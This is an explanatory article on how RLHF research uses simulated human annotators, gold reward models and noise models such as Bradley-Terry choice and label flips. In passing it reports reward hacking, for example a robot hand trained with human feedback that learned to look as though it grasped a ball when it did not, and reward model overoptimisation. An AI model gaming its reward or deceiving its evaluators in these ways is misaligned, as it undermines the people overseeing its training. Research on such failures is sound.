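# Simulated human annotators in preference learning: modelling noisy and imperfect feedback

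## What a simulated annotator is and why experiments use one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards behaviour that people prefer when nobody can write the preference as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A model fitted to their choices then scores new outputs, and further training steers the system towards high scores. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard step in building language models.

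In much RLHF research, a simulated annotator, which is a program that answers in place of a person, compares the outputs. In the simplest form, the program scores two outputs with a rule that is treated as the truth and picks the one with the higher score. More elaborate versions simulate mistakes, hesitation between similar outputs, or disagreement among annotators.

### The RLHF pipeline

The modern form of the pipeline goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Annotators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair they chose the better clip, called a tie, or said that they could not compare the two. The recorded answer is a preference label. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these labels to give preferred clips higher scores, and ordinary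 reinforcement learning then trained the agent to maximise this learned reward. These steps ran in parallel, so people kept comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour. When the labels instead came only from the start of training, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers and later ranked several model answers to the same prompt. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Developers often break such rankings into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, so the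 basic unit of data is still a pair. When several people label the same outputs, another step merges their answers, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate stage. Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups it with RLHF as preference fine-tuning. These methods also need preference labels, which a simulated annotator can supply.

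### Why researchers replace the people

Collecting human labels for a single training run is practical. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. Comparing methods requires many more runs. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested an addition to four existing algorithms on nine robot tasks with five random seeds each. With and without the addition, that makes 360 training runs, and every run needs its own labels because every agent behaves differently. They used a simulated annotator for these runs, and used their 16 human participants only for one algorithm on two easy tasks. For language models, simulated labels save money as well as time. Dubois, Li and colleagues, in *AlpacaFarm*, estimated that their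 simulated labels were 45 times cheaper than crowdworkers'.

Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, recommend it as a core part of any test suite because it allows every method to be tested with the same annotator. Researchers also know a simulated annotator's reward function exactly, which is impossible with a real person, so they can measure how much of the true reward the trained agent collects. This was one reason why Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built their benchmark for robot control on simulated "teachers", the usual word for annotators in that field.

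A method that works with a simulated annotator may fail with people. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. Of those that had, only 41% included non-experts. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, simulated annotators leave out fatigue, distraction, delays, misunderstood instructions, disagreement between annotators, and inconsistency in one annotator's answers.

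In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, once on error-free synthetic labels and once on the majority votes of 50 people per pair. The two sets of agents performed almost identically until the last round of feedback. After that, the standing agent earned 96% of the reward of a conventionally trained one if its labels were synthetic, and 61% if they came from the crowd. The figures were 91% and 80% for walking, and 60% and 53% for running. Metcalf and colleagues explain that people struggle to tell two nearly correct behaviours apart, while the program still detects the smallest difference in reward. However, the agents were scored with the same reward function that had produced the synthetic labels, so if people cared about something else in the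 figure's gait, agents trained on their labels would score lower for it.

Average scores can hide large differences between agents trained on scripted labels and agents trained on human labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on scripted labels averaged 78.6 and agents trained on human labels averaged 75.5, but on one walking dataset the scores were 108.1 and 90.8.

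A more basic worry is that people may not have a preference to report, whereas a simulated annotator always does. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, some human labels are not noisy readings of a hidden score, and adjusting the simulator's noise will not reproduce them.

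### The Bradley-Terry model and the rationality parameter

Most simulated annotators that make mistakes, and nearly all reward models, use the same choice rule. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

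Here $r(A)$ is the reward of A. For a video clip it is usually the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip. The multiplier β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect accuracy. Suppose A is better than B by exactly 1. With β = 0.2 the annotator picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. With β = 1 the figure is 73%, and with β = 5 it is 99%. Other gaps give other figures:

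| β | Correct at a gap of 0.2 | Correct at a gap of 1 | Correct at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Some values in the table repeat because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. An annotator with β = 5 and a gap of 0.2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a gap of 1, so β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. *DxHF* (2025) describes an annotator in which a language model scores the helpfulness of each text from 0 to 1 and the choice rule turns the scores into a preference. If two whole texts were scored that way, β = 1 would cap accuracy at 73%, even when one text is perfect and the other worthless. One remedy is to set the noise level directly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward until the average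 preference probability over its test set is 0.9.

The formula has two standard justifications. The first assumes that the annotator perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, this gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out the second, which assumes that a person settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best option by some fixed amount. The Bradley-Terry rule is the choice pattern with that average shortfall that builds in no further assumptions (technically, the one with maximum entropy), and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

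Both arguments rest on convenience or parsimony, not on findings about people. The formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows and that nothing except the gap affects them, and either claim could be false. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also points out that standard practice uses one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback, even though some comparisons invite more bias than others.

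### Two human models in one experiment

A human model is a rule that gives the probability of each human answer for a given underlying reward. An experiment with a simulated annotator uses two. The generating model produces the labels. The learner uses the assumed model to calculate how probable each label is under a candidate reward function, and searches for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable.

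The reward gap a learner infers from labels depends on the annotator model it assumes. If 73 of 100 labels favour A over B, a learner that assumes Bradley-Terry choice with β = 1 will infer a gap of about 1. If it assumes β = 5, the same labels imply a gap of 0.2. If it assumes β = 1 but also that one answer in ten is a random guess, the gap is about 1.13, because it attributes some of the 27 dissenting labels to guessing.

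The learner's model of the annotator need not match how the simulated annotator behaves. In the founding experiments, Christiano and colleagues' synthetic annotator never erred, but their learner assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right choice is. The mismatch apparently did little damage, as agents trained on 700 synthetic labels nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) observes that a learner using the plain Bradley-Terry formula can also fit error-free labels, by scaling up its rewards until the predicted choices are almost certain.

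Often, though, the same formula stands on both sides. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, used a large reward model trained on real human feedback as the source of truth. Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from its scores determined each simulated choice. The learner, a smaller language model with its own reward model, fitted its rewards with the identical formula, and the simulator's probabilities also served as the final test of quality. Under these conditions the new algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional one trained on 200,000. (The paper's much larger figure, a thousandfold gain at a million choices, is an extrapolation.)

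The simulator is far larger than the model being trained, so its preferences are not trivially easy to learn, and Asghari and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect the gains to carry over to people. All the algorithms compared benefited from the same match between the formulas, which makes their ranking more credible than the size of the gap. But the winning algorithm saves labels by asking about the pairs on which its own estimates disagree most, and the simulator answers these with exactly the error rate the learner assumes. If people find such pairs unusually confusing, the algorithm could save fewer labels with real annotators, and this experiment could not detect that.

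A matched test, in which the labels come from the same model the learner assumes, is still worth running, because a learner that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* first tests each candidate model on labels generated by that model, then on human labels. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also pairs experiments on people with simulations, using 50 synthetic participants whose choices follow the inference procedure's own model at β = 2. A learner that passes can recover a reward from the kind of labels it was designed for, but it may still fail to learn from people.

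### The parts of a simulated annotator

Every simulated annotator combines several separate modelling choices, though its designer may have made some of them by default. The first is the source of its true preferences, which may be the score of a game, a reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth (a gold reward model), or a language model asked for a verdict. The second is the type of random error, which may be the choice noise that β controls or a label flip, which reverses the answer with the same fixed probability for every pair.

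Pair-dependent error varies with the items being compared. Bradley-Terry noise varies this way only through the reward gap, but people's mistakes may also depend on how alike two clips look or how long two texts are. This kind of error probably matters in Metcalf and colleagues' study, where the crowd struggled once the behaviours became similar.

Experimenters also choose what the simulated annotator judges. The usual program adds up the reward in each clip, but people seem to look at other things. In a small user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers were shown each clip's total reward, yet for some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or roundabout. An experimenter who treats the reward total as the truth would have to record those answers as mistakes, though they seem more like correct judgments of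 the quality of the movement.

Finally, labels vary between annotators and within one annotator over time. Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement to new cases from annotators who have authority as representatives of the public. Disagreement among the first group is noise that a majority vote can remove, but among the second it is part of the information, which a simulation with a single true reward leaves out.

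### Imitating people or training a good model

Researchers build simulated annotators for two purposes. Some want to imitate people, mistakes included, so that results from simulation will also hold with human labels. Others want labels that train a good model. Experiments by Dubois and colleagues show that an annotator suited to one purpose may not suit the other.

To imitate human annotators, they assembled a pool of 13 annotators from different language models and prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels at random to reproduce overoptimisation, the point past which raising the learned reward lowers true quality. Overoptimisation appeared when they trained on human labels and on labels from the noisy pool. It did not appear when the annotator was a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people well but varied much less than they do. A researcher relying on that annotator would have concluded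 that one can safely optimise for much longer than one really can.

Then they had people judge the models against a fixed reference model, an older OpenAI system. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the comparisons, and the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 annotator won 50%. The model trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43%, about the same as the 44% for the starting model before preference training, even though the pool imitated human annotators better than the single annotator did. The flipped labels may explain this, because reversing a quarter of the labels halves the margin by which right answers outnumber wrong ones and so weakens the training signal. Dubois and colleagues therefore use the noisy pool to compare training methods and suggest the single GPT-4 annotator for training models that people will use.

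## Where the simulated annotator's true preferences come from

Every simulation needs a source of correct answers against which to define the annotator's errors. In robot and game control, this is usually a reward function that a programmer wrote for the task. In language-model research, it is usually a gold reward model trained on human comparisons.

### Hand-written task rewards

Simulated robotics tasks and video games come with a reward function, such as the distance a figure walks or the points a player scores. The simulated annotator uses this function to compare two behaviours, and the learner sees only the resulting labels. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) hides the task reward from its agents in this way and samples each label from Bradley-Terry probabilities. In one version, the annotator compares two single actions by how much future reward an agent would lose by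 taking each one and otherwise acting perfectly. Experimenters can calculate this loss only because they know the reward and can work out the best way to collect it.

A known reward lets experimenters score the trained agent. It also lets them change one kind of annotator error at a time while keeping the task and the scoring the same.

However, these experiments only use tasks whose goals can be written as a formula, while RLHF is meant for goals that nobody can write down. The formula usually covers a few measurable quantities and ignores the clumsiness that put off the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models*. It is also computed from the simulator's internal state, while a person sees only a video. Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train a robot hand, which learned to look as though it was grasping a ball when it was not. An experiment can't reproduce this failure if its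 feedback comes from a program that checks the ball's position, because the program would never reward the fake grasp.

### The gold reward model

There is no formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model to supply the simulated annotator's true preferences. Measuring overoptimisation requires scoring a language model repeatedly as training continues, and human labels would have cost too much.

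Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues as their gold model. They had it score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They produced 100,000 labels this way and kept 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each learned reward model and used the gold model to score the outcome.

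These labels contain no errors, so whatever goes wrong in Gao and colleagues' main experiments comes from the learned reward model, which has too few parameters or too little data to copy the gold model exactly. They also tried sampling labels from the gold model's preference probabilities, but the results were noisier.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the learned reward model selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the initial gold score to zero, they found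 that these curves fit the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation raises the gold score and β the rate at which that benefit erodes. Overoptimisation begins where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n this is at d = α/2β, where the gold score reaches α²/4β, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond the peak, the learned reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

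Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then successfully used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger learned reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Regularities this fine would be very hard to establish with human raters.

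The main limitation, as Gao and colleagues point out, is that labels can also differ from what people want. Optimising against that difference is a second source of overoptimisation, which can't appear when the labeller's score is the truth by definition. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models can be strongly correlated. Their gold and learned models were all built on GPT-3. If the models share blind spots, the learned ones probably match the gold model more easily than they would match a person, and overoptimisation in real settings would be worse than their curves show.

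### Flipped labels and ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt this design with public models. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, and their learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They ran each experiment once with error-free labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

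They put that disagreement at 25% to 40% of comparisons. A flip rate differs from a disagreement rate, because two annotators who each err independently on 15% of pairs disagree on about 25% of them, and two who err on 25% disagree on 37.5%. So the simulated labels match the noisier end of the human range.

Flipping labels also made overoptimisation easier to observe. Coste and colleagues could run best-of-n sampling only up to n = 12,500, and they found overoptimisation hard to see in that range with error-free labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it showed up clearly when they used a single learned reward model.

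As a remedy, they tested an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same labels from different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement removed overoptimisation in both conditions. Averaging alone did not remove it with flipped labels, because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still pull up the average.

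Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small KL divergence penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which substantially reduced its performance. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of labels flipped.

Tests with only clean labels would have shown a much smaller benefit from ensembles. The gold model makes this comparison possible because the flips corrupt only the training labels, not the final scoring. No experiment with human labels can separate the two as cleanly. The result depends on the errors being random. If annotators consistently overrated long answers, all five reward models would probably learn to do the same, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

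### How closely a gold model matches people

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the usual argument for gold models, which is that a small reward model imitating a large one stands in for a large reward model imitating a person, who is more complex still. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) relies on this argument when it reuses the AlpacaFarm gold model for several rounds of labelling and training.

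A gold model has to be more capable than the reward model that learns to imitate it, so a study that covers several model sizes may have to use more than one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for its smaller language models. For the larger ones, whose learned reward models are also larger, it uses GPT-4.1 Nano. This keeps the gold model hard to imitate, but the small and large models then have different targets, so a difference between their results may come from model size or from the change of gold model.

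Size also doesn't guarantee that a gold model shares people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that a gold model trained on two large sets of human comparisons, one of summaries and one of chatbot answers, predicted 75.2% of the labels in the validation data. Some of the errors must come from human inconsistency that no model could predict, and some probably come from real preferences that the model failed to learn. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, and the experiment leaves out both sources when it treats the gold model's scores as the true preferences.

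*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a gold reward as one that perfectly measures a user's preferences, which no reward model in these experiments does. It also proves that the harm from training on an imperfect substitute grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens. If the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, the same should apply to it, and its scores would be least reliable under heavy optimisation, where researchers most want to use them.

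None of this is a problem if the aim is only to find which algorithm best optimises a given target. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) takes this position explicitly. It uses a 340-billion-parameter reward model both to label its data and to score its results, arguing that any reasonable reward model can serve as the assumed truth. Using such an experiment to predict how many labels an algorithm would need from people is harder to justify.

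### When one simulator labels the data and scores the result

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a 2026 study from Google DeepMind, makes a prediction of this kind. It grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues fitted a simulator based on Gemini Pro to human comparisons and trained a reward model based on the far smaller Gemini Nano on the simulator's sampled choices. The simulator then judged how good the selected answers were.

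In the newer study, the simulator is built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the learner is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The learner writes 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to its reward model each predict which answer would win in every possible pair. The simulator receives the pair on which these predictions vary most, and its choice is sampled. At the end, the simulator compares the trained model's answers with those of the original model on 1,000 new prompts. The trained model's win rate is the average probability that the simulator prefers its answer.

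By this measure, the new algorithm needed less than a tenth of the 200,000 labels that a conventional method collected on the original model's answers. Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to carry over to human annotators because the simulator is much larger than the learner. This size difference is a fair answer to the worry that the learner only has to recover a function it can represent exactly. Sampling the simulator's choices also makes the test harder than using error-free labels, as Gao and colleagues did.

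The size argument does not help with the scoring, though. Suppose the simulator scores confident wording higher than people would. The learner picks this up from the labels and writes more confidently, which raises its score. A more efficient algorithm learns this bias from fewer labels, and that counts towards its measured efficiency. The new test prompts protect against memorised answers but not against a bias that affects both labelling and scoring. The researchers also used the simulator's scores to tune their algorithms. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly a learner comes to score well with this simulator. The study did not measure how much of the improvement people would recognise, so it cannot show how much of the saving would remain if people judged the answers.

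Besides the choice rule that learner and simulator share, the projected thousandfold saving rests on an extrapolation. For each algorithm, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n choices with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves. At one million choices, the new algorithm's projected win rate equals that of the conventional method at one billion, or 5,000 times as many choices as the 200,000 in the experiment. When two such curves reach the same win rate, the number of choices one method needs is a power of the number the other needs, and the exponent is the ratio of their b values. The published figures imply a ratio of about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the projected saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

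The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as the reward gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 99% preference requires a gap of about 4.6 on the simulator's scale. With human judges, the win rate would probably level off sooner. If they answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues' learner assumed, no model could win more than 95% of comparisons.

### Changing the judge

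*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the selection of informative pairs with six simulated annotators: a weak reward model, a strong one, one specialised in safety, and three versions of GPT-5. With all of them, selecting pairs improved the win rate little or not at all over random choice. This shows that active selection does not always save labels, but it does not refute Asghari and colleagues, because the study used a different selection rule, which preferred pairs with a large estimated reward gap, and the language models it trained had at most 7 billion parameters.

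The same experiments show how misleading a single judge can be. With the weakest reward model, trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. The same judge supplied the labels and computed the win rate, which did not reflect the drop in accuracy.

Even the ranking of algorithms can depend on the annotator. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) compares two earlier methods of active exploration with ordinary online training, using a reward model as the annotator. One method learned much faster than ordinary training at the smallest model size but lost this advantage as the models grew. The other helped slightly at the smallest size and did worse than ordinary training at larger ones. Replacing the reward model with GPT-4o-mini reversed the two methods' results relative to ordinary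 training.

One precaution is to use more than one gold model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of two gold models built on base models from different companies. The two agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs, while judges from other model families agreed with their combined verdict on 85% to 87%. Because both gold models belong to the same series of reward models, the lower figures are probably a better measure of how reliable the combined verdict is.

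Wang and colleagues also stopped relying on the gold score once they had used it in training, because it was no longer a neutral measure. In some runs, they replaced the learned reward with the gold score on a random 2% of outputs and heavily penalised any output that the learned reward model had scored too highly. The share of the learned reward's gain that the gold score did not confirm fell from 41% to 20%, but outside judges' preference for the trained model over its starting point barely changed, from 66.6% of comparisons without the intervention to 67.2% with it.

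Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) faced a similar difficulty with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one, and it matched 79% of the vote-based labels on other pairs. They then compared reward models that give an immediate verdict with ones that reason first. According to the gold model, immediate verdicts trained better writers in seven of eight settings. But the gold model also gives immediate verdicts and comes from the same model family, so it may favour reward models like itself. When another judge compared stories from two of the settings, the writers trained on immediate verdicts won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage.

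In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories also began with the same line. Readers would notice this after a few stories, but a gold model that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it. Raychev and colleagues validated the gold model only on stories written by people, so its accuracy on the output of a heavily optimised model is unknown.

Very few studies of overoptimisation use people instead of a gold model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work is synthetic, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Its own more realistic test still uses another simulator, GPT-4o, to imitate human judgement.

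Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human judgements as the target. They start with collections of texts, such as summaries and translations, that several people have rated, and gradually give more weight to the texts that an automatic score favours. They measure the gain using the average human rating of the reweighted collection. For small shifts, theory predicts a gain of A√KL + B·KL, where KL measures the size of the shift. This curve has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. A depends on how closely the automatic score tracks the human ratings, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than with A alone.

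This method needs no gold model, but it reweights existing texts instead of testing new ones. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model, they went back to scoring with a reward model, and the gain was about half of what the idealised reweighting would give. They checked their predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.1, whereas choosing the better of two answers corresponds to 0.19, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went up to 10.

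## Random errors: choice noise, label flips, ties and skipped questions

Once an experiment has a source of correct answers, its designer has to decide how the simulated annotator will deviate from them. Researchers in robot control often use the simulated annotator that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref. It is a short program that can skip a question, declare a tie, choose inconsistently or reverse its answer.

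### B-Pref's simulated teacher

The program receives two clips of equal length, with the true reward at every moment, and goes through four steps:

1. It adds up the rewards in each clip. If neither total reaches a skip threshold, it gives no label and the learner drops the question.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it records a tie, which the learner treats as half a vote for each clip.
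3. Otherwise it samples a choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
4. It reverses that choice with probability ε.

In step 3, the clip reward R(A) that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula can count earlier moments for less than later ones:

$$R(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t(A)$$

Here H is the number of moments in the clip and γ is a discount of at most 1. All moments count equally when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the last moment has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. In a clip of 50 moments, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight, which imitates a person who mostly remembers how the clip ended. Steps 1 and 2 always use the plain totals.

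Lee and colleagues defined six teachers with this program:

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Skips | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | no | no |

Each of the other five teachers changes one setting of the Oracle. Real people presumably differ from the Oracle in several of these ways at once, and the program lets users combine the changes.

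Reward scales differ between tasks, so a fixed threshold would produce many ties in one task and none in another. Lee and colleagues therefore set both thresholds to 10% of the current agent's average reward over the length of a clip. If the agent averages 500 over an episode of 1,000 moments, it averages 25 over a 50-moment clip, and the threshold is 2.5. The threshold rises as the agent improves. They did not rescale β, which is 1 for the Stoc teacher in every task, so that teacher's error rate depends on the task's reward scale. The Mistake teacher errs on 10% of pairs in every task.

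### Training with the six teachers

Lee and colleagues tested the teachers on two walking tasks, with a two-legged and a four-legged figure, and on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE reuses old experience by rescoring everything the agent has done so far whenever the reward model changes. In these tests, both algorithms began with a phase of free exploration and queried the teachers on the pairs for which several reward models' predictions differed most. Each result summarises ten runs.

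PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks. Both learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never prefer the worse clip, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, barely helped against mistakes. On the four-legged walker, a hard task, agents learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from the Oracle.

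Later results suggest that the advantage of ties and skips depends on the algorithm. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *RIME*, with five runs each. On the four-legged walker, PEBBLE averaged 620 with the Oracle, 743 with the Equal teacher and 776 with the Skip teacher. With the same three teachers, a related algorithm, MRN, averaged 683, 667 and 653 respectively. The standard deviations ranged from 66 to 298, so both patterns are uncertain.

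### Why a tie can carry more information than a choice

The Oracle gives the same label whether one clip is better by 0.01 or by 10. For a definite choice, the learner's loss is −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap the learner predicts in favour of the chosen clip and σ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so every label pushes the two predicted rewards further apart. When the clips are almost equally good, the learner exaggerates the difference between them.

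A tie has the loss −½ ln σ(Δ) − ½ ln σ(−Δ), which is lowest at Δ = 0, so training on ties pulls the scores together. Allowing ties also makes the other labels more informative, because a definite choice from the Equal teacher means the gap exceeds the threshold. In a further test by Lee and colleagues, asking about the pairs on which the learner was least certain produced more ties than asking about random pairs, but still produced better agents.

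Skips probably help for a different reason. Early in training, many pairs show two failures, and having to rank one fall above another teaches the learner little about walking.

Choice noise carries information that the Oracle's answers lack. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and C beats D in 99%, the gap between C and D is larger, but the Oracle would give 100% in both cases. A learner needs many labels on the same or similar pairs to estimate these percentages, and until it has them, the wrong answers hurt its learning more than the extra information helps. That may be why the Stoc teacher did badly.

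### How flips differ from choice noise

Let P be the probability that the annotator would choose A without flips. A recorded label favours A if the annotator chose A and no flip occurred, or chose B and a flip did:

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives Q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½). As long as ε is below one half, Q is on the same side of one half as P, so the better option still wins more often, and a learner with enough labels can identify it.

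It gets the size of the gap wrong, though. A Bradley-Terry learner infers the gap from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. Without flips, the log-odds equal β times the true gap, so lowering β shrinks all gaps by the same factor. Flips hardly affect the order of magnitude of small gaps but put a ceiling on large ones. Since Q can never exceed 1 − ε, the log-odds can never exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.25, the rate that both Coste and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues used, the ceiling is ln 3, or about 1.1:

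| True gap | Log-odds at β = 1 | Log-odds at β = 0.5 | Log-odds at β = 1 with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.09 |

Flipping a quarter of the labels has the same effect as halving β when pairs are close, but when pairs are far apart the resulting data no longer fit any set of scores. Suppose A is better than B by 3 and B is better than C by 3. After flipping, the labels imply a gap of about 0.98 for each pair, so the gap between A and C should be about 1.95, but the labels for A and C imply only 1.09. If a learner assumes plain Bradley-Terry choice, the scores it fits will be a compromise between these figures.

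Choice noise and label flips also tend to affect different pairs. At β = 1, an annotator with choice noise mislabels a pair with a gap of 6 about once in 400 comparisons, while an annotator with 25% label flips mislabels the same pair a quarter of the time.

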